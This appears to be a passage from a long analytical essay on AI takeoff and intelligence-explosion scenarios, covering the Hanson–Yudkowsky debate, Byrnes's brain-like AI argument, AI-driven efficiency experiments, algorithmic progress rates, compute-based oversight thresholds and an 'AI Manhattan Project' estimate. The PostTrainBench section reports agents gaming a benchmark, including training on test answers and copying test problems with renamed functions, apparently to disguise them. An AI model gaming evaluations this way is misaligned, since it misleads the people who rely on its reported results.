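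Other readers also contested the reviewer's verdict on sharing. In the reviewer's favour, most leading models now use one basic design, the transformer, and developers routinely adapt models trained for one purpose to another. They can also merge some related models by averaging their internal numbers. But the other readers pointed out that averaging generally requires the models to share a starting point and their early training, and that companies still train most new systems largely from scratch. There was no simple way to move a learned fact from one language model into another.

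Yudkowsky seems to have been roughly right about this direct kind of exchange, but he underestimated how gains could spread in other ways. Hobbyists had already transferred some of GPT-4's abilities to smaller models by training them on text it produced, and a published improvement to the transformer could help almost everyone in the field. These routes stop many leads from lasting. But companies can close some of these routes by keeping their methods secret, and one reader noted that much of the algorithmic progress since GPT-3 was proprietary.

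It's harder to say who was right about insights. The reviewer cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. A critic answered that the main differences were more compute and the engineering needed to use it, and that the central idea behind the transformer was very simple. Current models also learn many skills using one general design, which doesn't fit well with Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc.

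Another reader complained that if people still can't agree on how a prediction turned out, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. I think the evidence on compute and shared methods is clearer than that. It supports Hanson's account of how humans build AI, but it comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. That makes it much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research, which is when Yudkowsky expected AI's improvements to make it better at improving itself.

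### Byrnes and the approach nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a version of Yudkowsky's scenario that could still happen despite the success of large language models. He thinks these models need huge amounts of compute and engineering because they are the wrong kind of algorithm. He expects someone to find a much more efficient approach that works more like the human brain, probably within 5 to 25 years.

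His main evidence that such an approach exists is the human brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a roughly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit into a genome of around 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. Yet people with essentially the same brain design went from living on the African savannah to inventing farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet.

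Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AI of this kind and run it at human speed. He expects training to take a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². A commenter put the 2025 price of 3 × 10²³ calculations at roughly $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000.

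He also expects very little warning. Language models became useful early because they learn by imitating human writing. A brain-like AI would have to learn from almost nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and might not do anything that existing models couldn't until it was nearly finished. He estimates that it would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The approach might go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and could even do so within a single training run.

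Unlike Yudkowsky's scenario, Byrnes's doesn't require the AI to improve itself. Human researchers would cause the jump by finding the missing idea, and self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. His scenario could therefore still happen even if the returns to AI research were too low for a software-driven explosion.

### Why the jump might be smaller

The best reply in the comments is that someone will probably build a bad version of the new approach first. If that version is a thousand times less efficient than the brain, a large company can still run it on a large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model. The commenter expected such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. This resembles the earlier example in which the project with the most hardware crosses each threshold first.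 At the sixfold annual improvement in that example, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take nearly four years. Byrnes doubts that the usual rates apply, because he thinks they depend on features specific to language models.

A simple core might still take a long time to get working. The same commenter thought someone could explain the essentials of modern language models in a 30-page guide, though they took researchers many years to develop. Another pointed out that evolution works through small changes, so the brain probably contains many innovations that were each useful on their own. If there are twenty, researchers might get a mediocre AI after finding a few and then have to work hard for the rest. This isn't conclusive, since one innovation could account for most of the benefit. Researchers might also find the pieces in a different order from evolution, and an incomplete set might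 not work at all, just as a steam engine copied part by part might not run until the last part is in place.

AlphaZero doesn't support a sudden jump as clearly as Byrnes suggests, either. The first commenter estimated that each tenfold increase in compute improved its play by two to four standard deviations of human Go ability. Going from a skilled player to one far better than any human would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that matches top human experts, the commenter expected only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, so a project that started with one gaming chip would need a large data centre to finish training in the same time.

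Another reader questioned whether one chip could hold a human-level system. Storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would fill the memory of 1,250 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. This comparison is very rough, because a brain-like algorithm may not need one stored number per connection. Still, 1,250 H100s would be only about 0.1% of the stock that Denain and colleagues attributed to OpenAI in 2025. Even if Byrnes's hardware estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, a fairly small company might still be able to afford the chips.

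Byrnes replied that early versions would attract little attention, because language models would already do everything those versions could. He also doubted that adding more imitation would help a brain-like system. But he expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines, which looks too pessimistic given how much of Anthropic's research is already done by AI. If the approach exists, a frontier company's AI may well help find it, and the company would have plenty of hardware for an inefficient first version.

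Given this evidence, a jump from a gaming chip to superintelligence seems unlikely to me, though it is quite plausible that a far more efficient approach exists. The commenter who gave the most detailed reply still put about a 20% chance on human-level AI within a decade, even if progress with current methods stalled.

### If a small team could do it

Dividing the world's chips among forty firms would do little to slow an intelligence explosion that needed only a few chips. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of AI once the method was known. A handful of researchers working on small demonstrations that hardly anyone takes seriously might find the method first, and governments could miss them even if they inspected every large data centre.

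The outcome would depend partly on whether the researchers published their method. If they kept it secret, their AI would have the enormous room to grow that Goetz imagined. If they published it, the biggest firms could run it on far more chips within days or weeks, and the advantage would return to whoever owned the most compute. The information leaks Hanson described would make the discoverers less likely to take over, but they would also give everyone else the method.

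A distributed effort would also be harder to slow down on purpose. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown could realistically happen only if a single group or consortium were far ahead, kept the algorithm secret and used its lead to test the AI carefully. He expects the delay to last months at best. Forty evenly matched firms wouldn't have that option, because any firm that paused for testing could expect another to carry on.

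## Experiments in which AI searches for more efficient AI

In the 2013 exchange about a Google-sized AI, the programmer predicted that a large AI would find a small, efficient one before any independent human team did. Nobody could test that at the time, but researchers have since used AI systems to make AI cheaper or better and published the results. An ideal experiment would give people and AI the same task, chips and deadline. The best-known experiments fall short of this. Google compared its AI with its engineers by how long each took, and an academic group compared ten hours of an agent's work with the finished products of whole companies. These experiments still show a fair amount about which improvements AI finds easily and who gains most from having them.

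### Savings in Google's data centres

Google's AlphaEvolve has produced some of the clearest savings. It uses language models to rewrite programs, and Novikov and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It works in rounds:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it.
2. The language models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes to the code.
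3. The system runs each new program and scores it.
4. It stores the results in a database, from which it picks programs that are both good and varied for the next round.

The method requires a test that a computer can run many times. It therefore works well for speeding up a calculation but poorly for inventing a new kind of AI, because nobody has a quick test for that.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Training involves multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), which a chip does by cutting each grid into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the grid and many details of the chip, so expert engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules and timed them on Google's own AI chips. It used half of the grid shapes for the search and the other half to check that the rules worked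 more generally. The new rules made this part of the calculation 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while the same kind of work had taken the engineers several months.

AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors that no other job can use. Using a simulation of Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve found a short formula for matching jobs to machines. After Google adopted it everywhere, the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up an already heavily optimised part of a large language model by 32%.

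Google uses the tiling rules and the scheduling formula in its daily operations, so these gains are more than laboratory results. They are still small compared with the overall pace of progress. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, matching one year's progress would take

$$\frac{\ln 6}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 178$$

separate savings of 1%. People also chose the problems and wrote the tests. On the other hand, AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues let it use only a small language model, so the much better models of late 2026 would probably find more.

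Large firms have more reason to look for savings like these, because a search costs about the same whether the result will run on a thousand chips or a million. In the earlier example of one giant firm and forty smaller ones, a 0.7% saving frees twenty times as many chips for the giant firm as for any smaller one, so the giant firm can justify searches that a smaller firm would skip. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced that AlphaEvolve is now generally available to the company's cloud customers, so smaller firms can at least rent the tool.

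### Better algorithms on paper

Goetz thought a large AI would take a long time to shrink itself, partly because an algorithm with a lower order of complexity appears only about once a decade for a given problem. A lower order of complexity means that the number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. AI has now produced several such algorithms, including some that people had sought for decades.

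AlphaEvolve found one for multiplying matrices. Using a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969, a computer can multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in 49 multiplications. It can also apply the method to larger matrices by repeatedly dividing them into blocks. Some other methods need fewer than 49 multiplications, but they don't extend to larger matrices in this way. For 56 years, nobody found one that did and that worked for ordinary real or complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that needs 48, so the number of multiplications for matrices of width n grows as

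$$n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.792} \quad\text{instead of}\quad n^{\log_4 49} \approx n^{2.807}.$$

For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, this means about 12% fewer multiplications. (Theorists know methods with lower exponents, but they are faster only for impractically large matrices.) Gemini's faster training came from the tiling rules, which didn't change the underlying mathematics, rather than from this discovery.

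Two results from October 2026 are much more important to theorists. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood for about 25 years, the exponent has to grow in proportion to n for any algorithm. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent grew like the square root of n, for example, going from 100 variables to 10,000 would raise it from 10 to 100, instead of from 100 to 10,000.

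An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. That is about 58 eight-hour days of thinking at the human thinking speed that Denain and colleagues used to count digital workers. These figures exclude the training of the model and any failed attempts. OpenAI's AI independently reached a similar result at about the same time, so neither of the two rival firms got far ahead.

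The other result concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps, and many theorists had assumed that no algorithm could get the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two theorists simplified and strengthened.

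Goetz was writing about how often people improve the algorithm for a given problem, so two breakthroughs on different problems don't directly contradict him. But they undermine his use of the claim, because an AI that can make such discoveries need not be limited to the usual human pace.

However, neither result makes AI cheaper to run. The new 3SUM exponent reduces the number of steps by a factor of $n^{0.0008}$. For a list of a billion numbers, that is a saving of less than 2%, even if the new method has no extra overhead. To halve the work, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ entries, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), worked out when OpenAI's algorithm starts to do anything cleverer than try every combination. Even the faster of its two versions does so only for puzzles with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables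 and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. (Szeider's calculation covers OpenAI's algorithm and doesn't apply to Anthropic's.)

A language model also spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, so even a practical method for 3-SAT would do little to speed it up directly. A lower order of complexity could matter elsewhere, such as in the attention step. In a standard transformer, this step compares every token with every other token, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. A smaller exponent could save a lot of computation if the model stayed equally capable. AlphaEvolve's 32% gain was in this step, but it came from using the chip more efficiently and left the exponent unchanged.

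The mathematical results are therefore good evidence against the view that the first very capable AIs would lack the insight to redesign anything, but weak evidence about how soon an AI could run on a thousandth of its present hardware. Designing efficient AI also differs from proving a theorem, because a computer can check a proof step by step, whereas someone usually has to train a model to find out whether a new AI design is any good.

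### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training, a real part of that work. Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip, but no starter code, data or advice. Its goal was to raise the model's score on one test as far as possible. Four models and seven tests, covering areas such as mathematics, programming and medical advice, made 28 combinations.

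The human baseline was the developer's official post-trained version of each model. These versions averaged 51.1%, while the raw models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. Even this slightly overstates what the agents achieved, because raw models often fail by putting their answers in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, with no training, raised the average to 18.1%.

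The comparison is also unfair to the agents, because official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours. Yet the agents sometimes won when they could concentrate on one skill. On a test of how well a model calls outside software, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, a model trained by an agent scored 91%, compared with 84% for another company's official model, even though that company had trained its model specifically to use tools. But Google was trying to make a model good at many things, and the agent's model may have been good at little else.

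The 89% should also be treated with caution because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the answers to this test, which were stored online under a misleading label. Rank and colleagues used another AI to look for cheating and gave any run it flagged the raw model's score, but they acknowledge that it could miss cases. Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful agent overall, also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. In one run, it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, apparently to disguise the problems. A company that relies on AI to find efficiency gains would have to check that the gains were real, which takes staff and compute.

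The agents mostly followed known methods and spent their effort on choosing data and adjusting settings. All of them relied mainly on training the model to imitate worked examples, and only the Claude agents also used reinforcement learning. More time didn't always help. Claude Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues offered twenty hours, agents often quit before ten. Giving each of these agents more compute would have been a poor way to get better ideas.

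Agents have done less well at speeding up training. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a model similar to GPT-2 in the shortest time. A 2025 benchmark based on it measured how much of the human competitors' progress AI agents could reproduce. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up, even with hints about what people had done. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the programmer's prediction. The result is already dated, though, because agents have improved quickly. On PostTrainBench, the best Claude score rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months.

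*TrainExplorer* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same problem with the same chip and time limit. It also tests systems built specifically for post-training. One of these, AutoTrainess, guides the agent through a fixed sequence of steps that incorporates human expertise, so its results are partly due to people. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of practice tasks in post-training. It uses records of agents' attempts to train a model to do post-training better, which is a small version of the loop in which AI gets better at improving AI.

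A distributed research effort could run experiments at this scale, because thousands of companies and universities could afford them. To run Claude Opus 4.6 on all 28 combinations, Rank and colleagues paid $600 to $750 for the use of the model and up to about $840 for the chips, which comes to less than $60 per trained model.

### How fast AI gets cheaper

Outside these experiments, people and AI together have been improving efficiency very quickly, though the exact rate is unknown. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed in the first stage of training to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates about sixfold a year. It combines many tests into one scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never given the same test.

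MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, estimating that developers reduced the compute needed to match an already achieved ability by between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers probably used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Because inefficient models are easy to improve on, the figure is a poor guide to progress in the best methods, but it may be a reasonable guide to how soon others can match a large developer that used compute inefficiently.

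The rate determines how long a hardware advantage lasts. Suppose, as before, that a firm has twenty times as many chips as each of its rivals and that everyone learns of new methods at once.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed | Time for the smaller firms to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold a year | 2.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6-fold a year | 1.7 years |
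| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16-fold to 60-fold a year | 9 to 13 months |

Faster progress in efficiency shortens the large firm's lead in calendar time, as long as the new methods spread. If the large firm keeps them secret, the smaller firms have to find their own.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had been the main cause of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is less than five times as many as GPT-4 took. Denain and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 could complete a training run of this size in about ten days.

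Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, gave more details the same day, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish expects AI progress to speed up as AI takes over more research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He also thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. If he is right, a firm could lead through better methods as well as more chips.

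These figures cover the training of the finished models but leave out the experiments that Anthropic ran to learn how to train them, so they don't show that compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A fairly small final training run may depend on a large research budget, and an outsider with enough chips for the run but no access to the research might do much worse.

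These experiments make AI development harder to monitor. Some laws and proposals apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. McCandlish warned that this threshold would miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out a similar problem with plans for an international agreement. One plan would let researchers publish efficient algorithms, on the grounds that inspectors could watch every computing cluster large enough to use them. But inspectors would have to watch more clusters as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls. A commenter replied that Anthropic's statement was about most of its models and that the largest ones may well have used more.

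One alternative is to measure models instead of chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. This measure would capture gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute, but it would miss progress from the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The limits would be much easier to apply to a handful of companies willing to share their figures than to thousands of groups working separately.

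The rate of efficiency gains also affects how likely an intelligence explosion is. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli models two ways AI can speed up AI research. More capable AI can take over a larger share of the tasks, while more efficient AI can do more of the tasks it has already taken over, using the same chips. In the model, a software-driven explosion requires fast enough progress on both, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. Capability seems to be improving quickly enough, but efficiency is on the borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and the uncertain rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all other factors combined. Whether AI can raise this rate therefore matters a great deal.

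### Gains that small experiments miss

Some methods for making AI more efficient help only when the training run is large, so researchers can't find them by testing only on small models. Someone with a few chips therefore can't find all the improvements that Google can.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson et al., 2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it helps at small scales and keeps helping as models grow. A compute-dependent advance helps large models but does little for small ones, or even makes them worse. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It didn't look very useful when it appeared in 2019, because researchers tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory. It became important once models were large enough for memory to run short.

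The team trained a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, with and without various improvements. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the model would need to do equally well without it. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5. The literature suggests that the transformer itself, which the team classes as compute-dependent, gives a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of gains to date.

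That percentage is not very reliable, because the team measured the small gains themselves but took the large ones from other people's work, and they tested only one size of model. They also left out post-training and methods that let a model reason for longer before answering, both of which have contributed a lot to recent progress. The general pattern is better supported, since it fits the earlier finding that efficiency has improved faster for the largest training runs than for small ones.

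A little algebra shows how a gain can depend on scale. Suppose a model's error falls as $k_1C^{-a}$ with the old method and as $k_2C^{-b}$ with the new one, where C is the compute used for training. To match the new method at C, the old one needs G times as much compute, where

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a-1}.$$

If a and b are equal, the gain G is the same at every scale. If b is even slightly larger, the gain keeps growing as training runs get bigger. Below some scale, the gain is less than 1, so the new method is worse than the old one.

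*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token. The design might give a gain of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ calculations and 4 in a run of 10²⁵. The PostTrainBench budget of ten hours on one H100 allows at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. If the same trend held down to that size, the gain would be slightly below 1. An agent that tried the design in a training run on that budget would reasonably conclude that it was a bad idea and drop it.

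Scale dependence makes a software-driven explosion less likely. Some past efficiency gains came from using existing ideas in ever larger training runs, and those gains would stop in such an explosion because the supply of chips stays fixed. Davidson agrees but thinks the effect is small. In his example, someone who compares runs of 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ calculations would credit algorithms with most of a fourfold gain that came from having more compute. The mistake would be much smaller for someone who measures progress every few months, because training runs barely grow in that time. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure it this way, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the matter.

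It's less clear how much scale dependence favours one giant project over many smaller ones. Josephson thinks access to large-scale compute is a significant research advantage. Davidson had argued that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments instead of testing every idea in a full-sized training run, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though few organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that what leading companies call a small experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Most independent researchers can't run experiments of that size, but a firm with a fortieth of the world's chips could run a great many at once.

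The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much a developer can do with a smaller budget. US export controls limited its access to the best chips, so it had a strong reason to economise. The final training run for its DeepSeek-V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. DeepSeek therefore needed a fairly large cluster, but not the largest one.

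A single large firm has a clearer advantage if an idea needs testing at 10²⁵ calculations. A firm with as many chips as OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 could finish such a test in about a day, while a firm with a twentieth as many would need nearly three weeks. Forty smaller firms could still run more tests together than the large firm if they had more chips in total. But AI companies usually keep even the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, and they have little incentive to tell rivals which ideas failed, so several of the forty could easily spend three weeks each testing the same idea that doesn't work.

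## Pooling a nation's computing power in one project

Forty firms that hide their failures from one another will repeat some of the same experiments. A government could prevent this by putting the firms' chips and staff into one project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a project of this kind, like the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can). Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how much compute the project could draw on, but took no position on whether the US should start one.

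In their version, the US government pools private companies' AI resources and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak.

### From a budget to a training run

The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, which would have been about $122 billion in 2025. Apollo peaked at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed Apollo's share for three years in a row and converted the money into calculations:

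1. Computing hardware takes 80% of the budget.
2. An H100 chip performs about 22 billion calculations per second for each dollar it costs. This improves by 30% a year, so three equal budgets buy 3.99 times as much as the first one alone.
3. The project uses all its chips for a single training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
4. The chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed, but using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones makes them twice as fast.

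Multiplying these together gives

$$0.8 \times 3.99 \times (2.44\times10^{11}) \times (2.2\times10^{10}) \times (8.64\times10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2\times10^{29}$$

calculations. The hardware amounts to about 17 million H100s. With the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, both numbers would be half as large.

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to US companies at 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of these chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, although the speed assumptions in step 4 give only 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, or roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The budget calculation alone gives about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute.

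The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that trend reaches 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2029 and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP a few months later. A national project that reached this scale by the end of 2027 would be one and a half to two years ahead of the trend. Berg and Ho attribute about a year of that lead to pooling alone, because they thought a merger would give the largest existing project four to five times as much compute.

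### The same estimate in late 2026

The spending assumption is now out of date. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than two and a half times the Apollo-sized budget. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total investment in AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. A government that spent only Apollo's share would add about a quarter to what companies already invest, so a national project could now contribute mainly by pooling computing power.

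The hardware has also arrived early. The world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and companies had bought about 20 million. The stock had tripled in a year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it, by Epoch AI's count. If they kept that share and the stock grew as expected, they would pass 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year before Berg and Ho expected US companies to reach that number. By the end of the year they would have at least 34 million, enough to perform about 2.3 × 10²⁹ calculations in a 100-day run.

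Electricity looks like a bigger problem than it did in 2025. Berg and Ho thought 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, a little more than New York City uses on average. They considered this manageable even at a single site because US companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. But according to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws 1.246 gigawatts for the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. At that rate, 27 million would draw nearly 23 gigawatts. Berg and Ho seem to have reduced the power requirement to match the 40% utilisation in step 4, but a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed can still draw most of its full power. More efficient chips would close part of the gap.

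A project spread over many sites would avoid this problem, because the chips it took over would already have power. But it couldn't soon gather them in one place. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site would take about two and a half more years to grow from Colossus 2's present size to 27 million.

A training run of 10²⁹ calculations would also leave no computing power for customers or experiments. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a thousandth as much compute to train. Berg and Ho point out that companies usually work up to a much larger run through a series of smaller ones, which takes time. So although their number measures the pool's size well, it is a poor forecast of how a merged project would use that computing power.

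### Who has the compute

The number of chips a company owns can differ from the number it uses to develop and run its AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use, while Google and Meta own huge numbers but use many of them to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and adverts people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the five largest US developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The last two columns below compare those estimates with a world total of 16 million.

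| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world total | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 10 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 13 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 26 |
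| All five merged | 6.13 million | | 38% | 2.6 |

The world total is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how long new chips wait before companies switch them on. If the total is between 12 million and 20 million, OpenAI's headroom is between about 7 and 11, and the merged project's is between 2 and 3.3. If a government went further and requisitioned all the chips the five big owners have, including those that serve cloud customers, its headroom would be only 1.4.

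Pooling would help OpenAI less than Berg and Ho's range suggests. OpenAI would have 3.5 times its own compute, which equals about eleven months of growth if compute quadruples each year. SpaceXAI would have ten times its own compute.

OpenAI's headroom has probably shrunk since then. Forecasts that Epoch AI cites imply that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their compute in 2026. If the world total tripled, OpenAI would end the year with about 15% of it and a headroom of 7. This is close to the April 2025 forecast in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) that the largest two or three companies would each have 15–20% by the end of 2027.

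Some concentration is happening through contracts, without any merger. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. At the start, they could grow fivefold by taking over the rest of the world's compute, but by then they could grow only about 1.25-fold that way. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require worldwide investment to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

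A developer can't quickly buy as much computing power as it could gain by pooling, because larger orders take longer to fill. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. A merger could give a project several times more compute as soon as the legal and engineering work was finished.

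China has far less to pool. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the country's largest, has 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated how much power the site could support from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, so each unit of compute takes about two and a half times as much electricity as at Colossus 2. It projects that the site will grow to only 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

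Horinger has about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei has sold. By March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000, each with about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. All of them together would equal about 690,000 H100s, or 40% of what OpenAI alone was using a few months earlier. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. The Hudson Institute cites a wider gap, with Huawei's 2026 output at 1–2% of US production.

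China also has foreign chips. Dean put its share of the world's compute at about 12% and expected the country to direct more and more of it to a single national effort. If China's share is still about 12%, pooling all of its compute would create a project about the size of OpenAI. A US merger would be more than three times as large.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Pooling gives a project more AI researchers and more compute for experiments. If extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, a firm can get much of the benefit without pooling as its software improves. Otherwise, the firm needs more chips, and a merger is the quickest way to get them.

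Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so careful thinking about which experiments to run can replace some of them. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and more labour soon stops helping unless compute grows too.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If firms respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee, labour and compute are probably easy to swap. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

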